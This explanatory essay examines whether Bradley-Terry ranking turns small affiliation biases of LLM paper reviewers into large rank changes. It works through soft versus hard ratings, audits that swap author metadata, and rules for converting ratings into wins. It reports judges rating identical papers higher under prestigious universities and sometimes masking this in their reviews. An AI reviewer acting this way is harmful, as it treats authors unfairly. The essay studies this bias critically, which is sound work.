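# Can Bradley-Terry ranking turn small rating biases into large rank changes in AI-graded peer review?

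## AI review ratings, pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Large language models now review scientific papers, sometimes assisting human reviewers and sometimes replacing them. A model in this role, called a judge, either rates a single paper, often with a whole number from 1 to 10, or reads two papers and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that began with ranking chess players, combines many such picks into one ranking of all the papers.

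Suppose an AI judge rates a paper 6.21 when the author works at a little-known university and 6.25 when the identical text carries the name of a famous one. This small difference may be enough to move the paper past many others, because a large machine-learning conference receives thousands of submissions, many of them close in quality. To understand the effect of the bias, we need to know how many places the paper gains and which step between the judge's rating and the final ranking causes the gain.

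Two studies each cover part of this question. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) changed only the author's details on otherwise identical papers and compared the ratings down to hundredths of a point, but did not fit a Bradley-Terry model. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a Bradley-Terry model to rank 7,158 conference submissions, but its judge only chose one paper or the other, and its prompt had no field for author details to vary. No published experiment appears to follow a bias all the way from the judge's internal probabilities to the final rank. The answer therefore has to combine algebra and worked examples with measurements from separate studies, and it matters which of these each claim rests on.

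### Hard and soft ratings

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a number. Before it writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When a judge reaches the point in its review where the overall rating belongs, most of the probability falls on a few numbers. With invented figures, the two versions of the paper above might look like this:

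| Author's university | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Famous | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The hard rating is the judge's most probable integer rating, which is 6 in both rows. The soft rating, s, is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. It is 5 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.62 + 7 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.03 = 6.21 in the first row and 6.25 in the second. The difference of 0.04 is the rating bias, δ, which is the change in a paper's soft rating that comes from something irrelevant to its quality.

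So the judge treats the two authors differently, but the integer ratings don't reveal it. Integer ratings can also exaggerate a bias. If 6 and 7 had started with nearly equal probabilities, say 0.45 and 0.44, the same small shift in probability would have changed the hard rating from 6 to 7, making a bias of a few hundredths look like a full point.

The judge writes its comments on a paper before it gives the rating. To compute the soft rating, Vasu and colleagues therefore let the judge write its most probable comments, hold those fixed, average over the possible ratings, and round the result to two decimals. A different author name can also change the judge's comments, so the gap between two soft ratings includes both the name's direct effect on the rating and any effect it has through the comments.

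### From comparisons to scores

Ratings are known to be inconsistent. One judge's 6 may be another's 7, and the same judge's ratings may drift after an update. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which proposes finding papers near the acceptance line and sending them extra reviewers, argues that comparisons between two papers suffer less from this problem. These comparisons don't directly give an overall order, but the Bradley-Terry model can produce one from them.

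The model gives each paper i a score, θᵢ, and sets the probability that paper i beats paper j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two papers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring paper a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

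The model can also be written in terms of strengths, πᵢ = exp(θᵢ), so that the odds of i beating j are πᵢ to πⱼ. Its central assumption is that odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that no set of scores fits a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

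The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. The absolute level is therefore arbitrary, and software sets it by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. A judge that is equally generous to every paper does not change the ranking, but one that favours some papers over others can.

To find the scores, one starts from the record of who beat whom. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to that whole record, which is the product of the probabilities of all the individual outcomes. The usual method picks the scores that make this product as large as possible. To see what that requires, take the logarithm of the likelihood and ask how it changes as θᵢ rises. Each win of i over j contributes 1 − P(i beats j) to the slope, and each loss contributes −P(i beats j). Added up, the slope equals the number of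 wins that paper i actually has minus the number that the model expects it to have. At the maximum the slope is zero, so for every paper

observed wins of i = sum of P(i beats opponent) over all its comparisons

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the same condition in terms of teams and games. It implies that once the list of comparisons is fixed, the win totals contain everything the fit uses (statisticians call them a sufficient statistic). A bias can therefore affect a Bradley-Terry ranking only by changing how many comparisons some paper wins.

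### Three papers by hand

Suppose a judge compares each pair among papers A, B and C 15 times. A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each by 11 to 4. In total, A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8.

A simple procedure, which Butler and Whelan credit to the mathematician L. R. Ford, finds the strengths by repetition. Give every paper a strength of 1. Then replace each strength by

new πᵢ = wins of i / sum over opponents j of (nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

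where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. In the first round the bottom of the fraction is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15 for every paper, so the strengths become 22/15, 15/15 and 8/15, or 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53. A is now 2.75 times as strong as C. Putting the new values back in raises that ratio to 3.50, and the next round to 3.76. The procedure is slow but it settles, and it settles at strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

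| Pair | Judge's verdicts | Wins the fitted model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–4 | 10–5 |
| A against C | 11–4 | 12–3 |
| B against C | 11–4 | 10–5 |

The fitted win counts are slightly off for every pair but add up to the correct total for each paper: 10 + 12 = 22 for A, 5 + 10 = 15 for B and 3 + 5 = 8 for C. The model cannot match the pairs because it requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C, and this judge favours A over C no more than it favours A over B. Taking natural logarithms of the fitted strengths 4, 2 and 1 and centring them on zero gives scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69.

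If A had won all thirty of its comparisons, no finite fit would exist, because the likelihood would keep growing as A's score rose. Ford proved that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every split of the papers into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Fang and colleagues note that the common remedy is to penalize large scores.

### Logits, Elo points and half wins

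The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 60% is 0.41, and 90% is 2.20. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores is the logit of the win probability, so the scores are in logits.

Many publications convert Bradley-Terry scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so one logit is 400/2.303, or about 174 points. On a scale centred on 1000, papers A, B and C would have 1120, 1000 and 880 points. *ProReviewer* (2026), which compares AI systems that write reviews, reports its results in Elo points. On one criterion, its best system has 1272 points and its weakest has 760. The gap of 512 points is 2.95 logits, so the best system should win about 95% of its direct comparisons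 with the weakest.

Arena, a site that ranks language models, multiplies its coefficients by 400, adds 1000, and calls the change purely cosmetic. The change doesn't affect the order of the models, but converting a gap in points back into a probability depends on both the multiplier and the base of the logarithm. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms, but only about 2.7 to 1 (one logit) if they are natural logarithms.

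The basic model does not allow ties, but a judge that gives integer ratings will tie many papers. *ProReviewer* follows the common rule of counting a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose that in the fifteen comparisons between A and B, the judge had preferred A seven times, called eight ties, and never preferred B. A would then have 7 + 4 = 11 wins and B would have 4. These totals and the fitted scores are the same as before, even though B never won a comparison outright. Butler and Whelan concede that half wins violate the assumptions behind the model's probabilities, but they find the rule workable when the aim is only to estimate strengths. Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats ties more carefully by adding a parameter for how often they occur, and its fitting condition also counts a tie as half a point.

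A Bradley-Terry fit can use any fraction of a win, not just half. If a judge states that it prefers A with a probability of 0.55, the fit can credit A with 0.55 wins and B with 0.45. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call this soft Bradley-Terry, and call the version that uses only win-or-lose verdicts hard Bradley-Terry. A soft rating belongs to one paper and is in rating points, while soft Bradley-Terry uses preferences between two papers, so a study can use either without the other. When a judge's stated probabilities agree perfectly with some set of scores, soft and hard Bradley-Terry produce the same ranking. Real judges often contradict themselves, and Qian and colleagues explain that the hard version can then be more robust.

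### Three things "amplification" can mean

The claim that a ranking amplifies a small bias has at least three meanings, and one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Amplifying a bias can mean increasing the score gap. The score bias, c, is the change in a paper's Bradley-Terry score that comes from the same irrelevant cause as the rating bias, δ. Because δ is in rating points and c is in logits, each has to be compared with how widely the papers differ on its own scale. Suppose δ is 0.04 and c is 0.1. If soft ratings vary across papers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the rating bias is 8% of that. If the quality spread, τ, which is the standard deviation of the papers' true Bradley-Terry scores, is 1.25 logits, the score bias is also 8% of the spread. In that case, the bias has not grown relative to the differences between papers, although the number for c is 2.5 times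 the number for δ.

A small rating bias can also raise a paper's win rate, by an amount that depends on which papers are compared. In a metadata swap, a judge rates the same paper twice with only the author's details changed. In the invented example, the hard ratings tie at 6 and the soft ratings give the famous university a win. If the same shift of 0.04 appeared in every paper, the famous university would win none of the swaps on hard ratings and all of them on soft ratings, although the bias is the same. A shift ten times as large would also win every swap on soft ratings, so the win rate in a swap shows how consistent a bias is but reveals little about its size. When two different papers of equal merit are compared, a score bias of 0.1 logits, or 17 Elo points, raises the favoured paper's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%.

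The third meaning of amplification, and the one authors would care about most, is the number of places gained in the ranking. If paper B in the three-paper example gains the same 0.1 logits, it stays second because A is 0.69 logits ahead. With fifty more papers evenly spaced between B and A, the same increase moves B past seven of them. B gains these places only because more papers now have scores close to its own. The first two kinds of amplification have not increased, since B's score rises by the same amount and its chance against a previously equal paper is still 52.5%.

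## What token-level ratings show about affiliation bias

Vasu and colleagues came closest to measuring rating bias directly. They took 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and changed only the author line. The sample had twelve papers from each of 21 sub-fields, six accepted and six rejected. They attributed each paper in turn to sixteen universities and research institutes, eight ranked high in the usual league tables (including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua) and eight ranked lower (including Savannah State in the United States, Rostock in Germany and Gondar in Ethiopia). They paired each institution with one male and one female name typical of its country, which gave 32 versions of every paper.

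Nine language models reviewed the papers. The prompt asked for a brief, "extremely selective and critical" review that listed strengths and weaknesses before giving a rating from 1 to 10. For each paper, Vasu and colleagues compared the 16 versions attributed to higher-ranked universities with the 16 attributed to lower-ranked ones, making 256 comparisons, and counted how often each group had the higher rating. They used hard ratings for all nine models and soft ratings for the seven whose weights are public. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current judges.

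The author names match the university's country, so moving a paper from MIT to Gondar changes the author's apparent nationality as well as the university. But the university has an effect even when the names stay the same. MIT and Savannah State share the same two American names, and GPT-4o mini still rated 51 papers higher under MIT and only 13 higher under Savannah State. With QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, the counts were 72 and 22.

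The audit also compared two famous universities, which serves as a useful control. GPT-4o mini rated 30 papers higher under MIT than under TU Munich, and 29 higher under TU Munich. In total, 59 ratings changed, compared with 64 when the universities were MIT and Savannah State. So almost any change to the author line changes about a quarter of this judge's ratings. The university's prestige has little effect on how many ratings change, but a large effect on whether they rise or fall.

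### Hard and soft ratings compared

The main example is Ministral 8B, a small open model. On accepted papers, the higher-ranked university wins 4.3% of comparisons on hard ratings, loses 1.5% and ties 94.2%. On soft ratings, it wins 68.6%, loses 26.6% and ties 4.8%. An earlier version of the audit, with half as many papers, had nearly the same split.

Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias. Wins rose from 4.3% to 68.6%, but losses grew slightly more in proportion, from 1.5% to 26.6%, as ties fell from about 94% to 5%.

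The published percentages allow a fairer comparison of hard and soft ratings, which Vasu and colleagues do not make. Without ties, the higher-ranked university wins 74% of comparisons on hard ratings and 72% on soft ones. The published percentages can also be converted to logits by treating "higher-ranked" and "lower-ranked" as two players in a Bradley-Terry model. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the higher-ranked side's advantage is 0.06 logits on hard ratings and 0.90 on soft ratings, a fifteenfold difference. If ties are excluded, the advantages are nearly equal, at 1.05 on hard ratings and 0.95 on soft ratings.

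The table repeats the calculation for three other judges. Each cell gives the hard figure first and the soft figure second.

| Judge and papers | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won by the higher-ranked side | Logits, ties as half wins | Logits, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, accepted | 94.2% / 4.8% | 74% / 72% | 0.06 / 0.90 | 1.05 / 0.95 |
| Mistral Small, accepted | 80.5% / 4.9% | 72% / 69% | 0.17 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
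| QwQ 32B, accepted | 67.5% / 20.5% | 70% / 63% | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, accepted | 97.2% / 15.5% | 61% / 67% | 0.01 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rejected | 95.1% / 13.3% | 82% / 70% | 0.06 / 0.73 | 1.49 / 0.86 |

When ties count as half wins, soft ratings always show a larger advantage than hard ratings. When ties are dropped, the preference is weaker on soft ratings than on hard ones for Mistral Small and QwQ 32B. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is stronger on soft ratings for accepted papers and weaker for rejected ones, although the hard-rating figures for this judge come from very few comparisons that weren't ties.

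Soft ratings break ties that hard ratings leave, and this accounts for all of the hidden bias in Ministral, Mistral Small and QwQ 32B. Ministral's hard ratings favor the higher-ranked side 74 to 26 when they don't tie. If that split held across the 95.2% of comparisons that its soft ratings decide, the higher-ranked side would lead by 46 percentage points, but its actual lead is 42. For Mistral Small and QwQ 32B, the hard split also predicts a larger lead than the soft ratings show. For Llama 3.1 70B on accepted papers, broken ties account for about 18 of the 29 points.

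In twelve of fourteen cases (seven models, each on accepted and rejected papers), the higher-ranked side wins a smaller share of the decided comparisons with soft ratings than with hard ratings. The two exceptions are the two Llama 3.1 models on accepted papers, where hard ratings decide fewer than 5% of comparisons.

### Does alignment mask the preference?

Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable output, may hide affiliation bias without removing it.

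The soft ratings show that Ministral favors higher-ranked universities as strongly where its hard ratings are identical as where they differ. Even if every comparison it decides on hard ratings went the same way on soft ratings, the higher-ranked university would still win about 72% of the remaining decided comparisons. Someone who saw only the hard ratings could miss this and think that the bias affects just 6% of comparisons, perhaps a few borderline papers, and that the judge treats everyone else equally.

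It is less clear that alignment is the cause. Any judge that has to answer in whole numbers will produce many ties when only a paper's author line changes, whether or not it was trained to be fair. Comparing a model before and after alignment training would help separate the two explanations, but all nine models had already been through some form of post-training. If alignment specifically suppressed favouritism in the written rating, the hard split should be closer to even than the soft split, but in twelve of fourteen cases it is further from even. This isn't decisive, because soft ratings also count tiny differences that may be mostly noise, and these pull the soft split towards even.

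The strongest evidence for masking is in the text of the reviews. QwQ 32B wrote that it did not recognize Dong A University in Vietnam as a top institution but "that shouldn't bias the review", then rated the paper 6, compared with 7 for the MIT version. On another paper, it wrote that an author from Savannah State might be making a first submission to a top venue, and rated that version 8, compared with 7 for the MIT version. Remarks like these look like a learned caution about bias that sometimes fails to correct the rating and sometimes overcorrects it.

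The gender results are also harder to explain by ties alone. When Ministral rated accepted papers from Gondar, male names won more often on hard ratings (3.9% to 2.3%), but female names won more often on soft ratings (51.9% to 38.2%). Soft ratings could not reverse the preference if they only broke ties in the same proportion as the hard-rating wins. However, hard ratings decided so few comparisons that the reversal could be chance. The direction of the gender effect varies across the nine models, while all nine favour the higher-ranked universities.

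### How sure, and how large?

The 256 comparisons for a paper come from only 32 reviews, so they are far from independent, and the percentages look more precise than they are. Vasu and colleagues therefore also test the direction of the bias with one vote per paper. The higher-ranked side then wins 87.9% of papers with Ministral, 90.5% with Llama 3.1 70B and 94.2% with GPT-4o mini.

These figures also leave out ties, although the description of the test does not mention it. For Ministral, the stated 95% interval of 77.1% to 94.0% and the p-value of 2.4 in a billion both match 51 wins out of 58 papers exactly, so the other 194 papers must have been ties. The numbers for Llama 3.1 70B fit 19 wins out of 21 papers, and those for GPT-4o mini fit 81 out of 86. If Ministral's ties are included, the higher-ranked side wins on 20% of papers, loses on 3% and ties on 77%. The test leaves almost no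 doubt about the direction of the bias, but a win rate from any metadata swap is weak evidence of its size.

These win rates don't carry over to a ranking of different papers. When a paper is compared with itself, there is no quality gap, so a soft rating of 6.22 against 6.21 counts as a full win. Between different papers, the bias changes the winner only if it outweighs the existing difference between them.

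Swap results alone don't show how much an affiliation helps a paper against other papers, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that a famous university adds 0.02 points to the soft rating on average, and that the difference between two versions of the same paper also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.035 points. If this variation is normally distributed, the famous university wins 72% of swaps, as it does with Ministral. Suppose also that soft ratings across different papers have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When a paper from a famous university is compared with a different paper, the gap between them is usually so much larger than 0.02 that the famous university wins only 51% of the time, an advantage of about 0.05 logits. If both the bias and the random variation were ten times as large, the famous university would still win 72% of swaps, but it would win 60%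 of comparisons between different papers, an advantage of 0.41 logits. The 0.90 logits from the previous table would overstate the advantage in both cases.

Vasu and colleagues report neither the average shift in rating points, δ, nor the spread of ratings across papers, though they must have had both to compute their percentages.

Their hard ratings allow a rough estimate of the average shift. If the two ratings in every decided comparison differ by exactly one point, the average shift is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, divided by 100. For Ministral this gives 0.03 points on accepted papers and 0.04 on rejected ones, and for GPT-4o mini it gives 0.09 on both. The largest value is 0.19, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on rejected papers, and the smallest is 0.005, for Llama 3.1 8B on accepted ones. Nearly all the pairs of ratings quoted in the audit differ by one point, but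 one pair is 8 and 6, so the true averages may be somewhat higher. The average shift in soft ratings should be similar to that in hard ratings if the papers' soft ratings lie at all distances from the point where the integer changes, but no one has checked this.

An author's publication record and seniority influence ratings more than the university does. Vasu and colleagues also gave the same author either 100 publications in top venues or none. On accepted papers with a lower-ranked university, GPT-4o mini preferred the version with 100 publications 52.4% of the time and never preferred the other. By the same rough method, that is a shift of at least half a point, almost six times the effect of the university. On rejected papers with a lower-ranked university, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated a senior principal investigator above an undergraduate 47.6% of the time and below one 1.6% of the time.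 Rankings could therefore contain much larger biases if judges see a full author profile than if they see only an affiliation.

### Flipped accept and reject decisions

A shift of a few hundredths of a point matters to a conference mainly if it changes which papers get in. Vasu and colleagues simulated this for four of the judges. They used each judge's ratings without author details to set an acceptance threshold, then counted how many decisions flipped when they added a university. The threshold was the 31.7th percentile of the ratings, chosen to match the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. Taken literally, that would accept about two thirds of the papers instead of one third, so either the description contains an error or the simulation was much more lenient than the conference.

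| Judge | Accepted to rejected, higher-ranked university | Accepted to rejected, lower-ranked university | Rejected to accepted, higher-ranked university | Rejected to accepted, lower-ranked university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

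QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when they were attributed to a higher-ranked university, but it also accepted 17.5% when they were attributed to a lower-ranked one, so most of the change comes from adding an author at all. The two DeepSeek models instead become harsher when any university is listed, famous or not.

The affiliation bias is the difference in flip rates between the two kinds of university. For QwQ 32B, the bias is 4.0 percentage points among rejected papers and 4.8 among accepted ones. Each percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of papers out of 126, so these differences are five and six papers. Across the four judges, the bias ranges from three to nine papers. It has the same direction in all eight comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is much smaller than the raw flip rates.

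Three to nine papers out of 126 is still a lot for a bias of this size. By the rough method above, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite shifts ratings by about 0.18 points on accepted papers, yet the choice of university changes the outcome for about 7% of them. Vasu and colleagues attribute this to the many papers close to the threshold. Whole-number ratings probably contribute too. Gemini's flips must come from hard ratings, since the audit has no soft ratings for it. The average shift in hard ratings consists of full-point jumps for a minority of papers and no change for the rest.

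### Other audits of prestige

An audit by Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Prestige over merit*, did find the average shift that is missing above. They had GPT-4o mini score ten published *PNAS* papers from 1 to 100, both as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. They attributed the papers to invented names at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. Each of the 40 names appeared with every university, so names and nationality can't explain the result. With 50 repetitions of each combination, they collected 80,000 scores for each role.

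| Role of GPT-4o mini | Mean score, high prestige | Mean score, low prestige | Difference | Standard deviation of all scores | Difference as share of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 82.49 | 81.66 | 0.83 | 10.43 | 8% |
| Reviewer | 72.36 | 72.00 | 0.36 | 7.45 | 5% |

Divided by ten to match a ten-point scale, the differences are 0.08 and 0.04 points. The rough estimate for the same model in the ICLR audit was 0.09. The agreement may be partly luck, because the papers, prompts and universities were so different, but it suggests that this judge's bias is below a tenth of a point. The size of the bias relative to the differences between papers is less certain. The standard deviations include random variation between repeated scores of the same paper, and all ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal. Ordinary submissions would probably differ more in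 quality, which would make the bias relatively smaller.

Howell and colleagues also found that revealing the author lowered the reviewer's rate of reject recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, while switching from a high-prestige to a low-prestige university raised it by only 0.5 points. As with the flips for QwQ 32B, comparing papers from a famous university with anonymous papers would have overstated the university's advantage, because the difference would include the effect of naming an author at all.

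Two other audits found no significant bias. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models that read images as well as text. Qwen2.5-VL gave a mean score of 7.44 for prestigious authors and 7.38 for less prestigious ones, and Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. These differences of 0.06 and 0.05 points could well be noise, but they are in the same direction as the shifts estimated above and within their range, so the result doesn't contradict the other audits. Detecting a bias this small requires either a very large sample or a test that compares each paper with itself.

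*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) is the clearest negative result. Five open models each assigned 200 medical papers to journal quartiles, with a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none. None of the models favoured prestige, and the effect sizes were negligible. But four quartiles are an even coarser scale than ten ratings, and the models used only part of it. Gemma 2 put 166 of the 200 papers in the third quartile under the prestigious affiliation and 168 under the less prestigious one. The study's chi-squared test also treats the three sets of verdicts as if they came from different papers, so it loses the main advantage of a metadata swap, which is that each paper can be compared with itself. Ministral's hard ratings, which tied in 94% of comparisons, could easily have looked unbiased under the same conditions.

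## How two ratings become a win, a loss or a tie

The Bradley-Terry model requires a result for each pair of papers, but a judge that rates papers one at a time produces only ratings, which must be converted into wins, losses or ties. Depending on the conversion method, the same small bias can change nothing or turn a certain loss into a certain win.

In an invented example, a judge gives paper A a 6 with probability 0.60 and a 7 with probability 0.40, so its soft rating is 6.40. When the author line names a famous university, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45 and the soft rating rises to 6.45, a rating bias (δ) of 0.05. Paper B gets a 6 with probability 0.57 and a 7 with probability 0.43, so its soft rating is 6.43, and its author line stays the same. The table shows A's expected credit against B under four conversions, with a tie worth half a win.

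| Conversion | A's credit without the university | A's credit with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hard ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take the sign of the soft-rating difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Draw a rating from each distribution | 0.485 | 0.510 | 0.025 |
| Turn the difference into a probability (T = 1) | 0.4925 | 0.5050 | 0.0125 |

The sign rule changes A's credit 40 times as much as random draws do and 80 times as much as the probability rule does. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't affect these differences, because it is fitted afterwards.

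### Comparing hard ratings

The simplest conversion is to give the win to the paper with the higher hard rating and count equal ratings as a tie. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining several judges, derives its comparisons this way before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. In the example, 6 is the most probable rating for both papers with or without the university, so A and B tie and the bias doesn't affect the result.

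The same conversion enlarges the bias for a paper near a boundary. If the probability of a 7 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the soft rating rises by only 0.02, but the converted rating jumps from 6 to 7, which is fifty times as much.

Suppose that 1,000 papers have normally distributed soft ratings, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each hard rating is the nearest whole number. About 477 papers then have a 6 and another 477 have a 7. If a shift of 0.02 raises a paper's soft rating from 6.49 to 6.51, its hard rating jumps from 6 to 7. It then beats the papers rated 6 instead of tying with them, and ties with the papers rated 7 instead of losing to them. Each of these changes is worth half a win, so the paper gains about 477 wins. On soft ratings, the same shift would move it past only about 16 papers. However, only about 2% of the papers are close enough to a boundary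 to gain anything on hard ratings from a shift of 0.02.

A finer scale does not necessarily produce fewer ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models rate pairs of AI-written responses, one of which was known to be better. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's hard ratings tied in 17% of pairs and those of Llama 3.1 8B in 35%. On a 99-point scale, the rate rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell to 24% for Llama. One likely reason is that judges favour round numbers. In one test on the finer scale, GPT-4o gave a multiple of five about 18 times as much probability as the numbers next to it.

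Hard ratings also disagree with the judge's own direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate responses on a five-point scale and also choose between them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs, including those where the ratings tied but the comparison had a winner. Soft ratings on a 100-point scale reduced this to 15%.

### Taking the sign of the difference

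Two items with the same hard rating often differ in quality. Where hard ratings tied on the nine-point scale, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that soft ratings were 72% accurate with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama 3.1 8B. Where hard ratings did not tie, the two kinds of rating were about equally accurate. Soft ratings therefore do better mainly because they break ties. Breaking ties also reveals most of the affiliation bias in the ICLR audit, since a conversion that is sensitive to small differences in quality is also sensitive to small biases.

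The sign rule gives a full win to the paper with the higher soft rating. Adding the university raises A's rating from 6.40 to 6.45, which turns a loss to B, rated 6.43, into a win. This lead of 0.02 points counts as a full win, just as a lead of two points would, so the size of the lead is lost before the Bradley-Terry fit begins.

Vasu and colleagues used this rule to count wins on soft ratings. Rounding to two decimals turns only the smallest differences into ties. The rule gave higher-ranked universities a 68.6% win rate with Ministral 8B, but a different conversion of the same ratings could have produced a much lower figure.

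In the example, A gains a win only against papers between 6.40 and 6.45, but against each of those it gains the whole win.

*TrustJudge* suggests counting any rating difference below a set tolerance as a tie. With a tolerance of 0.05, A and B would tie both with and without the university. But the university would still change A's results against other rivals. Against a rival at 6.37, A's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.08, and a tie becomes a win. Against a rival at 6.48, A's deficit shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03, and a loss becomes a tie. Each change is worth half a win instead of a whole one, but it can now happen in two ranges of rival ratings. If rivals are evenly spread, A gains as many wins in total as it would without the tolerance.

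### Drawing a rating from each distribution

Another option is to draw one rating at random from each paper's distribution and compare the two. Without the university, the possible results are:

- A draws a 7 and B a 6, with probability 0.40 × 0.57 = 22.8%.
- A draws a 6 and B a 7, with probability 0.60 × 0.43 = 25.8%.
- Both draw the same number, with probability 51.4%.

If a tie counts as half a win, A's chance of winning is 22.8% + 25.7% = 48.5%. With the university, A wins 25.65% of the time and ties 50.7% of the time, so its chance rises to 25.65% + 25.35% = 51%.

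The chance of a win follows directly from the two distributions and can enter the Bradley-Terry fit as a fraction of a win, so no random draws are needed. A single draw is very noisy, and it would take about 800 draws for a shift of 2.5 percentage points to be twice the standard error.

When all the probability lies on the same two neighbouring ratings, A's chance is exactly 50% plus half the difference between the soft ratings, so a bias of 0.05 always adds 2.5 percentage points. The effect is smaller if the judge spreads its probability more widely. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points for each rating, the same bias would add about 1.7 percentage points. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured an average spread of about 0.8 points for GPT-4o when it gave only a rating, and about 0.3 points when it wrote an explanation first.

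Random draws can also favour the paper with the lower soft rating, and they can even go in a circle:

| Paper | Possible ratings | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|
| D | always 6 | 6.0 |
| E | 7 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.4 | 5.8 |
| F | 8 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.6 | 6.2 |

E beats D in 60% of draws, D beats F in 60%, and F beats E in 64%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these results. Comparing hard or soft ratings cannot produce such a cycle, because each paper has a single number. Wang, Zhang and Choi found contradictions of this kind in at most 0.6% of triples with random draws.

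### Turning the difference into a probability

The last conversion applies a formula like the Bradley-Terry model's own to the soft ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)/T))

T is the number of rating points that count as one logit. With T = 1, A's chance rises from 49.25% to 50.5%. The smaller T is, the more a given difference matters:

| T | A's chance without the university | A's chance with it |
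|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.25% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 42.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The row for T = 0.5 matches the random draws in this example. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes the sign rule. The ratings alone do not determine T. Choosing it sensibly requires knowing how often a paper with a given lead actually wins.

The choice of conversion matters just as much in a metadata swap. In the previous section's invented example, the famous university won 72% of swaps under the sign rule, with an average bias of only 0.02 points. With random draws, if each distribution covers the same two neighbouring ratings, it would win about 51%. Under the probability rule with T = 1, it would win 50.5%.

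### Hard and soft Bradley-Terry

Qian and colleagues define hard and soft Bradley-Terry through the likelihood. If P is the model's probability that i beats j, one comparison contributes

P^y × (1 − P)^(1 − y)

In hard Bradley-Terry, y is 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses. In soft Bradley-Terry, which *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposed, y is the judge's probability that i is better.

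The probabilities are consistent if a single set of scores reproduces all of them. The probability rule guarantees this, because the soft ratings divided by T fit every pair exactly. The soft fit therefore returns these scores, up to an added constant, and ranks the papers in the same order as their soft ratings.

The hard version ranks papers in the order of their scores if every pair is compared, because the top paper beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on. But it loses the distances between papers. Papers with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0 get two, one and no wins, so the gap of 0.1 looks the same as the gap of 1.9. These results also have no finite fit, for the reason Ford gave, so the hard version needs a penalty on large fitted scores to produce finite estimates.

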